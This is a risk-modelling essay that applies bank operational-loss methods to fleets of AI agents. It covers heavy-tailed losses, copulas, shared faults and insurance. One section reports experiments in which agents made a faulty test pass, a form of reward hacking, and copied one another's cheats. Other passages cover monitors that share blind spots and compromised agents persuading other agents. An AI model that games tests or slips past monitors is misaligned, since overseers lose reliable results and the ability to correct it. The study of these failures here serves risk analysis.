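The Basel Committee's *Results from the 2008 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* (2009) shows how much of the total loss a few events can account for. It covers 10.6 million losses from 119 banks, worth €59.6 billion in total.

| Size of loss | Number of losses | Total amount | Share of amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below €20,000 | 10.4 million | €5.9 billion | 10% |
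| €20,000 or more | 171,882 | €53.7 billion | 90% |
| The largest 20 alone | 20 | €17.6 billion | 29.5% |

Losses of at least €20,000 made up 1.6% of the total number. Smaller losses averaged about €570, and the largest 20 losses averaged €880 million. The table somewhat understates the small losses, because many banks did not record losses below a threshold of several thousand euros. It may also understate the large ones, because the data stop at the end of 2007 or in March 2008, before the worst of the financial crisis.

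Among losses of at least €20,000, errors in executing transactions were the most common type, at 31% of events. Failures in dealing with clients and products, such as mis-selling, were only 18% of events but accounted for 52% of the money lost, mainly because of very large losses at a few firms. A bank that ranked its risks by frequency would therefore have ranked client and product failures too low.

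The ranking by amount isn't stable either. In the Committee's previous exercise, which covered 2001, damage to physical assets made up 29% of the total amount lost, largely because of the September 11 attacks. In the 2008 exercise, it made up 1%. Corporate finance's share rose from 2% to 28%. An analyst who used either set of figures to forecast the other would have been badly wrong about how losses were distributed, even with data from about 100 banks.

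Expected losses came to about 11% of operational risk capital at the typical bank, so adding up perfect per-action scores for that bank would have given roughly a ninth of the capital it needed to hold.

### Fitting the body and the tail

A single curve fitted to all of a company's losses will mostly reflect the small ones, because they are so numerous. Analysts therefore often split the severity distribution at a threshold u. For the body, below u, they can use the recorded losses themselves or a standard curve such as the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. For the tail, above u, they commonly use the generalised Pareto distribution:

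P(X > x, given X > u) = (1 + ξ(x − u) / β)^(−1/ξ).

Here β sets the scale, and a larger ξ means a heavier tail (the tail index is 1/ξ). This curve is used because, for a wide range of distributions, the part above a high enough threshold takes approximately this shape, whatever the body looks like.

Suppose 100 of a company's 2,000 recorded losses exceed the threshold u = $10,000, and a fit to those 100 gives β = $5,000 and ξ = 0.5. The chance that a loss above the threshold exceeds $100,000 is (1 + 0.5 × 90,000 / 5,000)^(−2), or 1%. Since 5% of losses pass the threshold, one loss in 2,000 should exceed $100,000.

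*Robust Estimation of Operational Risk* (Horbenko, Ruckdeschel and Bae, 2010) explains that a low threshold u lets ordinary losses distort the shape of the tail, while a high one leaves few data points. It also shows that with 5,000 recorded losses, five outliers are enough to make a direct estimate of the 99.9% severity meaningless, and that the usual way of fitting a Pareto tail is just as vulnerable to them.

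Horbenko and colleagues recommend "robust" methods, which limit how much any single loss can influence the fit and so make the estimate steadier from year to year. But they concede that nobody can be certain whether an extreme loss was a one-off or a sign of more to come. If it was a sign of more, a robust method gives too little weight to the most useful observation in the data.

Banks also supplemented their own loss records with databases of other firms' losses. Those databases have reporting thresholds that range from €20,000 to $1 million, so they heavily overrepresent large losses. An analyst can use them to estimate the size of losses above the threshold, but not how often losses occur. Public collections of AI incidents probably have a similar bias, since minor failures such as a misdirected email seldom make the news.

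### Computing the annual total

There is usually no formula for the distribution of L, even when the distributions of N and X are simple. The easiest way to compute it is Monte Carlo simulation:

1. Draw a number of events N from the frequency distribution.
2. Draw N losses from the severity distribution.
3. Add them up to get the total for one simulated year.
4. Repeat this for a million simulated years and sort the totals from smallest to largest.

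The 999,001st total estimates value at risk at 99.9%, and the average of the largest 1,000 estimates expected shortfall.

The estimate varies from one run to the next because only a small share of simulated years reach the tail. Shevchenko recommends at least 100,000 simulated years for the 99.9% level. Halving the error takes four times as many years. In one of his tests, with 1,000 lognormal losses a year, a million simulated years gave a standard error of about 0.9%. When he replaced the lognormal with a distribution whose tail index was 1, the error rose to 2.6%.

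Panjer recursion avoids random draws. The analyst rounds every loss to a multiple of some unit, such as $1,000, and calculates the probability of each possible total from the probabilities of the smaller ones. If f_j is the probability that a loss is j units and h_n is the probability that the year's total is n units, then for a Poisson number of events

h₀ = e^(−λ)

h_n = (λ / n) × Σ j × f_j × h_{n−j}, with j running from 1 to n.

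For example, let λ = 1 and let each loss be one or two units with equal probability. Then h₀ = 0.368, h₁ = 0.184 and h₂ = 0.230. The only error comes from the rounding, but the amount of computation grows quickly with the number of steps.

Fourier methods are faster than Panjer recursion. In Shevchenko's 2010 laptop test with 1,000 lognormal losses a year, a Fourier method took eight seconds and Panjer recursion took 3.6 hours. Fourier methods replace the severity distribution with its Fourier transform φ, which turns the addition of independent losses into multiplication. If the annual number of events is Poisson with mean λ, the transform of the annual total is exp(λ(φ − 1)), and reversing the transform gives the loss distribution. The analyst has to choose a largest total in advance. Any probability beyond it wraps around to the small totals, but a standard adjustment removes most of this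 error. Monte Carlo remains useful because it easily handles risks that depend on one another.

These methods compute the consequences of the distributions the analyst has chosen. Opdyke distinguishes the error in that computation from the errors of choosing the wrong distribution and of estimating its parameters from limited data. The last two errors are much larger, and simulating more years reduces neither.

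### When one loss dominates the year

With a heavy tail, a very bad year is usually one with a single enormous loss. Suppose that losses follow a Pareto distribution above $1,000 with tail index a:

P(X > x) = (x / $1,000)^(−a).

With a = 1.5, the chance that one of two losses exceeds $2 million is about 22,000 times the chance that both exceed $1 million. So if two losses add up to a huge amount, one of them almost certainly accounts for nearly all of it. By contrast, under the exponential distribution, which has a thin tail, the chance that a given loss exceeds $2 million equals the chance that two losses both exceed $1 million.

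Mathematicians call a distribution subexponential if, for large enough amounts, the chance that n losses together exceed x approaches n times the chance that one loss does. The Pareto and lognormal distributions both have this property. Write F(x) for the probability that a loss is no larger than x. With λ events a year on average, the property gives

P(L > x) ≈ λ × (1 − F(x)).

Value at risk at level α is the x for which this probability equals 1 − α. Setting λ × (1 − F(x)) = 1 − α and solving for x gives the single-loss approximation:

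VaR_α ≈ F⁻¹(1 − (1 − α) / λ).

F⁻¹ converts a probability back into a loss amount. With 100 losses a year and α = 99.9%, the formula uses the severity that only one loss in 100,000 exceeds, so the 99.9% level of the annual total depends on the 99.999% level of a single loss.

The approximation leaves out everything except the largest loss. A year with one enormous loss also contains about λ ordinary ones, so an analyst can add their expected cost when the mean severity exists:

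VaR_α ≈ F⁻¹(1 − (1 − α) / λ) + λ × E[X].

The running case's value at risk of $50.5 million has the same two parts. For events that cluster, *Percentiles of sums of heavy-tailed random variables* (Hernández, Tejero and colleagues, 2012) replaces λ in the added term with λ + D − 1, where D is the variance of the number of events, N, divided by its mean. In the earlier example of clustering, D is 5, so the added term grows by only 4%. Moderate clustering matters much less here than the shape of the severity tail.

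Both formulas can be tested against Shevchenko's precise calculations. The table uses two severity distributions, each with a median loss of $1,000. One is lognormal with a standard deviation of 2 on the log scale, and the other is generalised Pareto with tail index 1.

| Severity | Losses a year | Precise 99.9% value at risk | Single-loss approximation | With the mean added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
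| Lognormal | 10 | $1.78 million | $1.70 million | $1.77 million |
| Lognormal | 100 | $5.85 million | $5.06 million | $5.80 million |
| Lognormal | 1,000 | $21.1 million | $13.5 million | $20.8 million |
| Pareto, index 1 | 10 | $10.1 million | $10.0 million | No mean |
| Pareto, index 1 | 1,000 | $1,013 million | $1,000 million | No mean |

The simple formula is accurate to within about 1% for the heavier-tailed distribution. For the lognormal, it is 36% too low at 1,000 losses a year, because ordinary losses then make up a substantial part of the total. Adding the mean removes nearly all of this error.

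Both formulas hold only in the extreme tail, and *Understanding Operational Risk Capital Approximations* (Peters, Targino and Shevchenko, 2013) warns that they can be inaccurate elsewhere. For 100 Pareto losses a year with a tail index of 2, the single-loss approximation puts the 90% value at risk at about $32,000, which is far too low for a company whose losses average $200,000 a year.

### One hundred Pareto losses a year

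Suppose a company has 100 loss events a year on average, each at least $1,000, with Pareto severities. The single-loss approximation at 99.9% becomes

VaR ≈ $1,000 × (100 / 0.001)^(1/a) = $1,000 × 100,000^(1/a).

The answer depends almost entirely on the tail index.

| Tail index | Median loss | Mean loss | Single-loss approximation | With the mean added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1,414 | $2,000 | $0.32 million | $0.52 million |
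| 1.5 | $1,587 | $3,000 | $2.2 million | $2.5 million |
| 1 | $2,000 | Infinite | $100 million | No mean |

The approximations differ by a factor of more than 300, even though the median losses differ by a factor of only 1.4. The three cases would be hard to tell apart from the company's daily losses, but to survive a one-in-1,000 year, the company needs about half a million dollars in the first case and $100 million in the third.

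The correction for the mean also needs care when the index is just above 1. At 1.01 the mean loss is $101,000, so the correction adds $10.1 million, but almost all of that mean comes from losses larger than the one already counted. Hernández and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging only over losses smaller than the dominant one, which reduces the correction to about $1.1 million. Their version also works when the mean is infinite, as it is at an index of 1, where the correction adds a little over $1 million to the $100 million.

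The tail index also determines how fast value at risk grows with fleet size. In the formula, value at risk is proportional to λ^(1/a), so doubling the number of events multiplies it by about 1.41 when the index is 2, by 2 when the index is 1, and by 4 when the index is 0.5.

### The dispute over infinite means

With a tail index of 1 or less, the severity distribution has no finite mean, even though each individual loss is finite. With an index of exactly 1, losses between $1 million and $2 million are half as likely as losses between $500,000 and $1 million but twice as large, so both ranges contribute the same amount to the average. There are infinitely many such ranges, so the total never converges. The average of the recorded losses keeps rising as data accumulate, because eventually a loss exceeds all previous losses combined.

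Value at risk still exists in this situation, but expected loss and expected shortfall don't. A sum of exact per-action scores would be infinite, even if the fleet was very safe in most years.

The question became practical in 2004, when Marco Moscadelli of the Bank of Italy fitted Pareto tails to the losses that 89 banks had reported to the Basel Committee. For most business lines, the estimated tail index was below 1. Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin (2006) warned against accepting such models uncritically. One of their objections was that diversification no longer lowers value at risk in these models. If two identical businesses each have losses with an index of 0.5, merging them doubles the number of events and quadruples value at risk, so the merged firm would need twice as much capital as the two separate firms combined.

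Dutta and Perry (2006) compared several severity distributions on data from American banks and found that some heavy-tailed fits implied implausibly large capital requirements. They preferred the g-and-h distribution, which is made by stretching and skewing a bell curve, because it fitted the data well and gave more reasonable figures. Checking whether the capital figure is plausible is sensible, since a model that requires a bank to hold more capital than it has assets is of little use. But the modeller's idea of a reasonable answer then helps determine the choice of tail, and a bank's managers have an interest in what counts as reasonable.

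Others have deliberately chosen infinite-mean models. Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues argue for them by pointing to losses such as those at Barings and at Société Générale, the French bank that lost €4.9 billion in 2008. The Société Générale loss alone equals 8% of the total losses the 119 banks reported in the Basel exercise. It shows that severities can be enormous, but it can't establish whether the tail index is 0.9 or 1.2.

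A common objection to infinite-mean models is that a company can't lose more than it has. Capping losses makes the mean finite, but the tail risk can still be large. In the example with an index of 1, suppose that no single loss can exceed $1 billion. The mean loss is then about $14,800, and the expected annual loss is about $1.5 million. Value at risk at 99.9% is still about $100 million, since that is well below the ceiling. Expected shortfall at the same level depends on the ceiling, so an analyst who relies on one has to know where it is. The shortfall is about $330 million with a $1 billion ceiling and about $560 million with a $10 billion ceiling.

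Another reply is that the infinite means came from pooling data that differed in scale. Suppose three banks' losses all have a tail index of 2 but differ in size. The smallest bank's losses start at $1,000 and make up 90% of the pool. The middle bank's start at $10,000 and make up 9%, and the largest bank's start at $100,000 and make up 1%.

| Amount | Share of pooled losses that exceed it |
|---|---|
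| $1,000 | 100% |
| $10,000 | 10.9% |
| $100,000 | 1.1% |
| $1 million | 0.011% |

Up to $100,000, each tenfold increase in size cuts the share of losses above that size about tenfold, as a tail index of 1 would. The true index of 2 appears only beyond $100,000. In a sample of 1,000 pooled losses, about 11 exceed $100,000 and probably none exceeds $1 million, so almost all of an analyst's data would come from the range that suggests the wrong index. With 100 pooled losses a year, extrapolating from that range gives a value at risk of $100 million by the single-loss approximation. The correct figure from the same formula is $3.3 million.

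The empirical evidence is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. Horbenko and colleagues cite evidence that losses at individual banks have a finite mean but an infinite variance, which implies a tail index between 1 and 2, while pooled losses may not even have a finite mean. But a single bank has few extreme losses, so its data may not include the event that would show a heavier tail. If an estimated index is below 1, the analyst should first check whether the data mix different kinds of loss. If they don't, the analyst should look for a real limit on the size of a loss.

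### What carries over to agents

Agent operators have far more data on small errors than banks did. If a fleet makes about 1,000 wrong refunds a year, one year's log gives their frequency to within about 3%. The log also helps in estimating severity, and the refund tool may have a fixed limit that caps the loss from each error. The loss distribution approach works well for these frequent small losses, though simply adding them up would be nearly as good.

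The same log may record no severe losses. In ten years, the fleet in the running case would make about 10,000 errors of $500 each and have a 90% chance of no catastrophe. An analyst who fitted a severity distribution to that record would conclude that every loss costs $500 and estimate the 99.9% value at risk at $0.55 million. The correct figure is $50.5 million, and logging more small errors would make the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to that figure.

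Even if severe losses did follow the same curve as everyday ones, an analyst could learn little about them from the everyday ones. The standard error of a Pareto index a estimated from n losses is roughly a / √n. For the company with 100 Pareto losses a year and a true index of 1.5, a year of data therefore gives a 95% range of about 1.2 to 1.8. The corresponding single-loss values at risk run from $0.6 million to $15 million. This assumes the analyst knows the losses are exactly Pareto. Opdyke reports that, in practice, statistical tests are poor at identifying the right severity distribution from samples of this kind. He also cites a calculation by Shevchenko that an estimate within 10% of the true value would need 50,000 to 100,000 years of losses, even with a fairly light tail.

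Agents' severe losses probably don't follow the same distribution as their small ones, because they often come from a different mechanism. For example, an agent issues a wrong refund through a payment tool, but it can delete a database only if it has permission to destroy infrastructure. A tail fitted to the refunds describes only larger refunds, including some above the tool's limit. Pooling both kinds of loss in one sample would also be a mistake. An operator who replaces the underlying model every few months may also have to start a new series of loss data each time, whereas a bank could often treat several years of losses as one stable series.

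The approach still helps if the analyst models the two kinds of loss separately. Suppose a fleet's log records 1,000 small errors a year at an average of $500 each. The analyst also judges, from evidence outside the log, that a severe failure happens once in 20 years and costs at least $1 million, with a tail index of 1.5. The expected annual loss is $500,000 from small errors and $150,000 from severe failures. Severe failures contribute $1 million × (0.05 / 0.001)^(1/1.5), or $13.6 million, to the value at risk at 99.9%, and small errors add $0.5 million.

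| Change to the fleet | Expected annual loss | Value at risk, 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| None | $650,000 | $14.1 million |
| Half as many small errors | $400,000 | $13.8 million |
| Half as many severe failures | $575,000 | $9.1 million |

Halving the small errors reduces expected loss more than three times as much as halving the severe failures, but it barely changes value at risk. Only $0.5 million of the $14.1 million value at risk comes from the log. The rest depends on the assumed frequency, minimum size and tail index of the severe failures. If they happen once in ten years instead of once in 20, value at risk rises to $22 million.

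## Modelling failures that happen together

Suppose a company runs 100 agents and each has a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year, so it should expect one failure a year. If the agents fail independently, the chance that ten or more fail in the same year is about 1 in 13 million. Now suppose a tenth of each agent's risk comes from one shared fault, such as a bad update to the model they all run on. The expected number of failures is still one a year, but about once in 1,000 years all 100 agents fail together.

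If each failure costs $1 million, the two fleets compare as follows:

| Measure, per year | Independent failures | A tenth of the risk shared |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $1.0 million | $1.0 million |
| Value at risk, 99% | $4 million | $4 million |
| Expected shortfall, 99% | $4.4 million | $13.9 million |
| Chance of ten or more failures | 1 in 13 million | 1 in 1,000 |

Both have the same expected loss, as did the earlier fleets with identical scores, and the shared fault is too rare to affect value at risk at 99%. An analyst has to model how failures occur together to see the danger.

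### Correlation and copulas

The usual measure of how two losses move together is their correlation,

ρ = Cov(X, Y) / (σ_X × σ_Y),

where σ is the standard deviation. It runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 for independent losses. In the fleet with the shared fault, the correlation between any two agents' losses is only about 0.1. That sounds weak, but once one agent has failed, the chance that any other agent fails in the same year is 11% instead of 1%.

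The correlation alone does not determine how often many agents fail at once. For that, the analyst needs the full joint distribution of the losses. A copula is a function C that builds one from the separate distributions:

P(X ≤ x, Y ≤ y) = C(F_X(x), F_Y(y)),

where F_X(x) is the probability that X is at most x. Analysts can therefore model each risk by itself and choose the dependence afterwards. To simulate two risks with a Gaussian copula, for example, they draw two normally distributed numbers with correlation ρ, convert each number to a percentile, and look up the loss at that percentile of each risk's own distribution.

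Copulas with the same correlation can differ greatly in the tail. The tail dependence coefficient measures this. It is the limit, as the level α approaches 100%, of

P(Y > VaR_α(Y), given X > VaR_α(X)).

In words, it is the chance that one risk has an extreme loss given that the other has one, for ever more extreme losses.

A Gaussian copula with a correlation below 1 has a coefficient of zero. If the first normal number takes a very large value x, the second averages ρx, so it must exceed its own average by (1 − ρ)x to be equally extreme. That gap grows with x while the spread of the second number stays the same, so the probability shrinks to nothing. The t copula divides both normal numbers by the same random quantity, and when that quantity happens to be small, both results become extreme at once. Its coefficient is

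2 × T(−√((ν + 1)(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ))),

where ν is the number of degrees of freedom and T is the distribution function of Student's t with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. With ν = 4 and ρ = 0.5, the coefficient is about 0.25. It is about 0.08 even when ρ = 0.

| Both risks measured at | Gaussian copula, ρ = 0.5 | t copula, ν = 4, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 13% | 29% |
| 99.9% | 5% | 26% |
| 99.99% | 2% | 26% |
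| Limit | 0% | 25% |

Each percentage is the probability that the second risk exceeds its threshold, given that the first has exceeded its own. An analyst who checked the two copulas against data from ordinary years would see little difference between them.

A model can match each agent's failure rate and the correlation between failures but still misestimate the chance that many agents fail together. For the 100 agents, an analyst could fit a Gaussian copula so that each agent still fails in 1% of years and any two agents' failures still have a correlation of 0.1. This model would put the chance of ten or more failures at about 2% a year and the chance of all 100 failing at less than 1 in 100 million. The true chance is 0.1% in both cases.

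### Common-shock models

For a fleet of agents, it is usually more practical to model the shared faults directly. In a common-shock model, an agent fails either through a fault of its own or because a shared fault reaches it. The analyst lists what the agents have in common, such as a model version, a set of instructions, a tool, a login credential or a data file. For each item, the analyst estimates how often it fails, how many agents the failure would reach and what it would cost per agent. With invented figures, the list might look like this:

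| Shared fault | Chance per year | Agents affected | Cost per agent | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong data file | 10% | 20 | $5,000 | $100,000 |
| Faulty model update | 5% | 100 | $10,000 | $1 million |
| Stolen credential | 0.5% | 40 | $1 million | $40 million |

These faults add $260,000 a year to the expected loss, and the stolen credential accounts for $200,000 of that. The stolen credential also raises value at risk at the 99.9% level above $40 million. To get the full loss distribution, the analyst simulates many years, drawing whether each shared fault occurs and then each agent's own failures. If a fault would harm only some of the agents it reaches, the simulation can also draw whether each agent it reaches fails.

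A common-shock model uses inputs such as the number of agents that share a credential, which security staff can look up and dispute, unlike the degrees of freedom of a t copula. It is also clear how to update the model when the operator changes the fleet. Its main weakness is that it assigns zero probability to any shared fault that nobody listed. An analyst can add an entry for unknown shared faults, but will have to judge its rate.

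### Adding up the risks of separate parts

Banks faced the same problem when they had a value at risk for each category of operational loss and needed one for the whole bank. An April 2003 draft of the Basel II rules required banks to add the figures unless they could show, with a high degree of confidence, that their own correlation estimates were sound. Adding gives the right answer if every category has its worst years at the same time.

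Frachot, Roncalli and Salomon (2004), in *The Correlation Problem in Operational Risk*, argued that this was much too cautious. They worked out the correlation between two categories' yearly totals, L₁ and L₂, in the loss distribution approach. If only the numbers of events are correlated, then

cor(L₁, L₂) = cor(N₁, N₂) / (√(1 + c₁²) × √(1 + c₂²)),

where c is the standard deviation of a category's loss sizes divided by their mean. Loss sizes vary so much that c is large and the result is small. For lognormal losses with a standard deviation of 2 on the log scale, even perfectly correlated event counts give a correlation of only 1.8% between the totals. In simulations partly based on data from the French bank Crédit Lyonnais, the correlation was typically below 5%, and the three recommended assuming no more than 5% to 10%.

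The algebra is right, but it assumes that the sizes of losses in different categories are independent. A shared fault can break that assumption. For example, a thief with an administrator's credential can make both fraud and data loss more severe. A low correlation also doesn't rule out a joint disaster. Frachot and colleagues proposed this formula for the whole bank's capital:

K = EL + √(Σ ρᵢⱼ × (Kᵢ − ELᵢ) × (Kⱼ − ELⱼ)),

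where Kᵢ is the value at risk of category i at 99.9%, ELᵢ is its expected loss, and the sum runs over all pairs, including each category with itself. Treating each of the 100 agents as a category gives Kᵢ = $1 million and ELᵢ = $10,000. With a correlation of 0.1, which is correct for this fleet, the formula gives $34 million. In the year of the shared fault the company loses $100 million.

By 2008, some banks were using their own dependence models. The Basel Committee found that, among banks that reported figures, modelled dependence raised capital by a median of 8.3% compared with full independence and left it a median of 22.4% below the simple sum. If both medians described the same bank, a requirement of $100 million under independence would be $108 million under the bank's model and $140 million under the simple sum. The models were therefore much closer to assuming independence than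 to assuming that everything goes wrong at once. Only European and North American banks reported these adjustments, and a few years of losses could not show whether the adjustments were right.

Estimated correlations also depend on the length of the period over which losses are measured. Banks needed correlations between yearly losses, but they had so few years of data that they often used daily or monthly losses instead. *Estimating the correlation between operational risk loss categories over different time horizons* (Brown and Ly, 2023) shows that this choice can change the capital requirement significantly. An agent operator could make the same mistake. If a faulty update reaches half the fleet on Monday and the other half on Thursday, the two halves never fail on the same day, so their daily losses look unrelated even though their yearly losses are closely related.

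The sum of values at risk can be too low when losses have very heavy tails. Frachot and colleagues reason that if two independent categories each exceed their own value at risk once in 1,000 years, the whole bank would exceed the sum only once in a million years. This would be true if both categories had to have a terrible year together, but with a heavy tail, one enormous loss can exceed the sum by itself. For two identical Pareto tails with an index of 1.5, the total exceeds the sum about once in 1,400 years. With an index of 0.5, as in the earlier merger of two businesses, it does so about once in 700 years, which is more often than the once in 1,000 years used for each category.

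This can happen without a heavy tail, as it does with the 100 agents. Each agent has exactly a 1% chance of a loss, so its value at risk at the 99% level is zero. The agents' values at risk therefore sum to zero, but the fleet's is $4 million. Expected shortfall doesn't have this defect, because a fleet's expected shortfall is never larger than the sum of its agents' expected shortfalls. Here that sum is $100 million, which is cautious but too high to be very useful.

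### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Agents that run on the same model share its faults, and different models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both got wrong, and found that they often gave the same wrong answer. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on more than 99% of the questions they both missed. More accurate models had more correlated errors, so using better models may not make failures more independent.

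When models make the same mistakes, an operator gains less by asking several of them and taking the most common answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but voting provides no way to tell which one.

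*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured errors in forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Surprising outcomes account for some of this correlation because they make every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, but human forecasters face surprises too, and their errors are much less correlated.

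*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) is the most relevant study of rare joint failures. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems. Gaussian copulas fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.1% to 2.3%. A Clayton copula, which has tail dependence unlike the Gaussian ones, predicted 2.6%. Chen concludes that some problems cause every model to fail at once, and proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often this happens. This is the same pattern as the shared fault among the 100 agents, and it favours common-shock models over copulas. However, the 5.2% estimate is based on only 17 problems, and its 95% confidence interval is 3.0% to 8.1%.

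Correlated errors also weaken the common safeguard of having one model check another. If two monitors miss a share p₁ and p₂ of dangerous actions, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then the share that both miss is

p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula for false claims that two models both accept. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their errors were independent, 1% of dangerous actions would get past both, but a correlation of 0.36 raises this to 4.2%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it to 3.3%. Halving one monitor's error rate to 5% instead, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces it to 2.9%.

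The two correlations come from their tests of 15 open-weight models, in which a simple classifier predicted from each model's internal activity whether the model treated a claim as true. The average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted was only slightly lower for different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8% for the same family. With another type of classifier, it was higher for different families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. An operator who picks a second monitor only because it comes from a different developer may therefore gain very little.

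All of these studies count wrong answers to fixed questions, not losses from agents' actions. They are good evidence against assuming independence, but an analyst shouldn't use 0.77 or 0.36 as the correlation between two agents' losses.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also fail together because one influences another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents (counted once per round played). Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test. Agents could act honestly, by submitting correct code that failed or by stopping to report the faulty test, or they could cheat by making that test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer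 it expected.

In the first experiment, 7% of the agents that worked alone cheated. Other agents worked in teams and could read a file of their teammates' submissions, each labelled as accepted or rejected. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Someone who tested agents only on their own might expect about one cheater in a team of 16, but there could be 15 if teammates see an accepted cheat.

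Rejecting cheats only partly protected against further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the file still cheated. When a note said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. The agents may have treated the label as permission, but the file also contained code that worked, and no honest solution worked.

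Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels, and one planted agent in each network cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheaters grew from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so how far cheating spreads depends heavily on the task.

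One of the experiments also found a common cause of cheating in the agents' instructions. When these included a sentence saying that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated without seeing another agent do so. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 team agents cheated when their file was empty. An operator who puts such a sentence in every agent's instructions creates a shared fault, and a shared file can then spread the cheating.

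The results varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that another team found that an earlier Claude model copied such cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, which is a reason not to assume that any one developer's models are immune. All the networks used one OpenAI model, and every task was a programming problem with a single faulty test. The experiments show that misbehaviour can spread among agents, but they don't measure how often it does in real deployments.

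### Self-exciting failures and the contagion threshold

If one failure makes others more likely, the failures are self-exciting. The standard model is the Hawkes process, in which the rate of failures at time t is

r(t) = r₀ + Σ g(t − tᵢ).

Here r₀ is the rate of failures that start independently, and each earlier failure, at time tᵢ, adds an amount g that fades with time. The branching ratio b is the average number of further failures that one failure directly triggers. Each of those triggers b more, and so on, so one original failure leads on average to a total of

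1 + b + b² + b³ + … = 1 / (1 − b).

With b = 0.5, the total is 2. If tests of isolated agents suggest 100 failures a year, the fleet will have about 200. With b = 0.9, it will have about 1,000.

The count also becomes less predictable. Over a long enough period, its variance is 1 / (1 − b)² times its mean, or 4 times when b = 0.5. A yearly count that averages 200 then has a standard deviation of about 28, compared with 14 for independent failures. If b is 1 or more, the series has no finite sum, and a single failure can spread through much of the fleet.

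Nagaraj and Lee prove a version of this threshold for a large fleet whose agents are connected at random. If each agent has c connections on average and a compromise crosses each one with probability q, the branching ratio is b = c × q. Below 1, an outbreak stays small however large the fleet is. Above 1, an outbreak may still die out early, but otherwise it reaches a share S of the fleet, where

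S = 1 − e^(−bS).

An outbreak affects 31% of the fleet at a branching ratio of 1.2 and 58% at 1.5. A modest increase in connections can therefore turn a series of small incidents into an outbreak that affects most agents.

They also distinguish technical routes, such as a shared credential, from persuasion, in which a compromised agent asks another to do something harmful. If a compromised agent can spread the problem by either route, the two branching ratios add. A fleet with a technical ratio of 0.8 would look safe in an audit that checked only network access, but if persuasion adds 0.4, the total is 1.2.

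For faults in a shared model, Nagaraj and Lee show that a larger fleet doesn't dilute the risk. Let M be the loss per agent when the shared fault occurs, p its probability and μ the average loss per agent from other causes. As the fleet grows, the expected shortfall per agent at level α approaches

M × p / (1 − α) + μ,

provided that p is no more than 1 − α. For the 100 agents with the shared fault, M is $1 million, p is 0.1% and μ is about $9,000. At the 99% level, the expected shortfall is $139,000 per agent in a fleet of 100 and approaches about $109,000 as the fleet grows. Without the shared fault, it would start at $44,000 and approach the expected loss of $10,000.

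Agents that run on different models can still have a floor of this kind. Nagaraj and Lee show this for agents that copy one another more when conditions are bad, which makes their losses rise together even though they share no model or tool. Nagaraj and Lee call this assumption about copying a conjecture that no experiment has tested. In an earlier replication of a herding experiment, unprompted language models copied others less than human professionals had. All the parameters in the paper are illustrative, and its theorems do not establish the branching ratio of any real fleet.

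Contagion and a common cause are hard to tell apart in a log because both produce clusters of failures. The timing of the failures and the contact between agents can help. If 30 agents fail within a minute of a file update and have never exchanged messages, the file is the likely cause. If the failures pass from agent to agent over several days, contagion is more likely, and correcting the file would not stop them.

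### How insurers treat correlated losses

Insurance works best when losses are independent. An insurer with 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of a claim each year, can count on about 100 claims a year and set its premiums to match. If all the customers use the same AI model and one fault could affect them all, the insurer may have 10,000 claims at once.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Some insurers now cover particular AI failures. Since 2018, for example, Munich Re has insured companies against a model's performance getting worse over time. Many older policies neither mention AI nor exclude it, so it is uncertain whether they would pay. Other insurers are removing the uncertainty by refusing cover. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, has published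 exclusions for losses "arising out of generative artificial intelligence", and the insurer W. R. Berkley has filed its own.

Leung and colleagues consider dependence on a few large models the clearest new problem for insurers. They cite Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a very large AI loss at one company but could not easily price a mistake by a model's developer that caused losses at many companies at once. The exclusions are often broader than needed to address this concern, since they can also remove cover for an ordinary mistake by one company's agent.

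The study relies mostly on what insurers say in public, so it can't show which claims they would pay. Still, an operator should read its policy before subtracting expected insurance payments from its worst-case loss. The insurer is likely to face the most claims in the same year that a fault in a widely used model hits the whole fleet.

### What separate models, segmentation and staggered updates can remove

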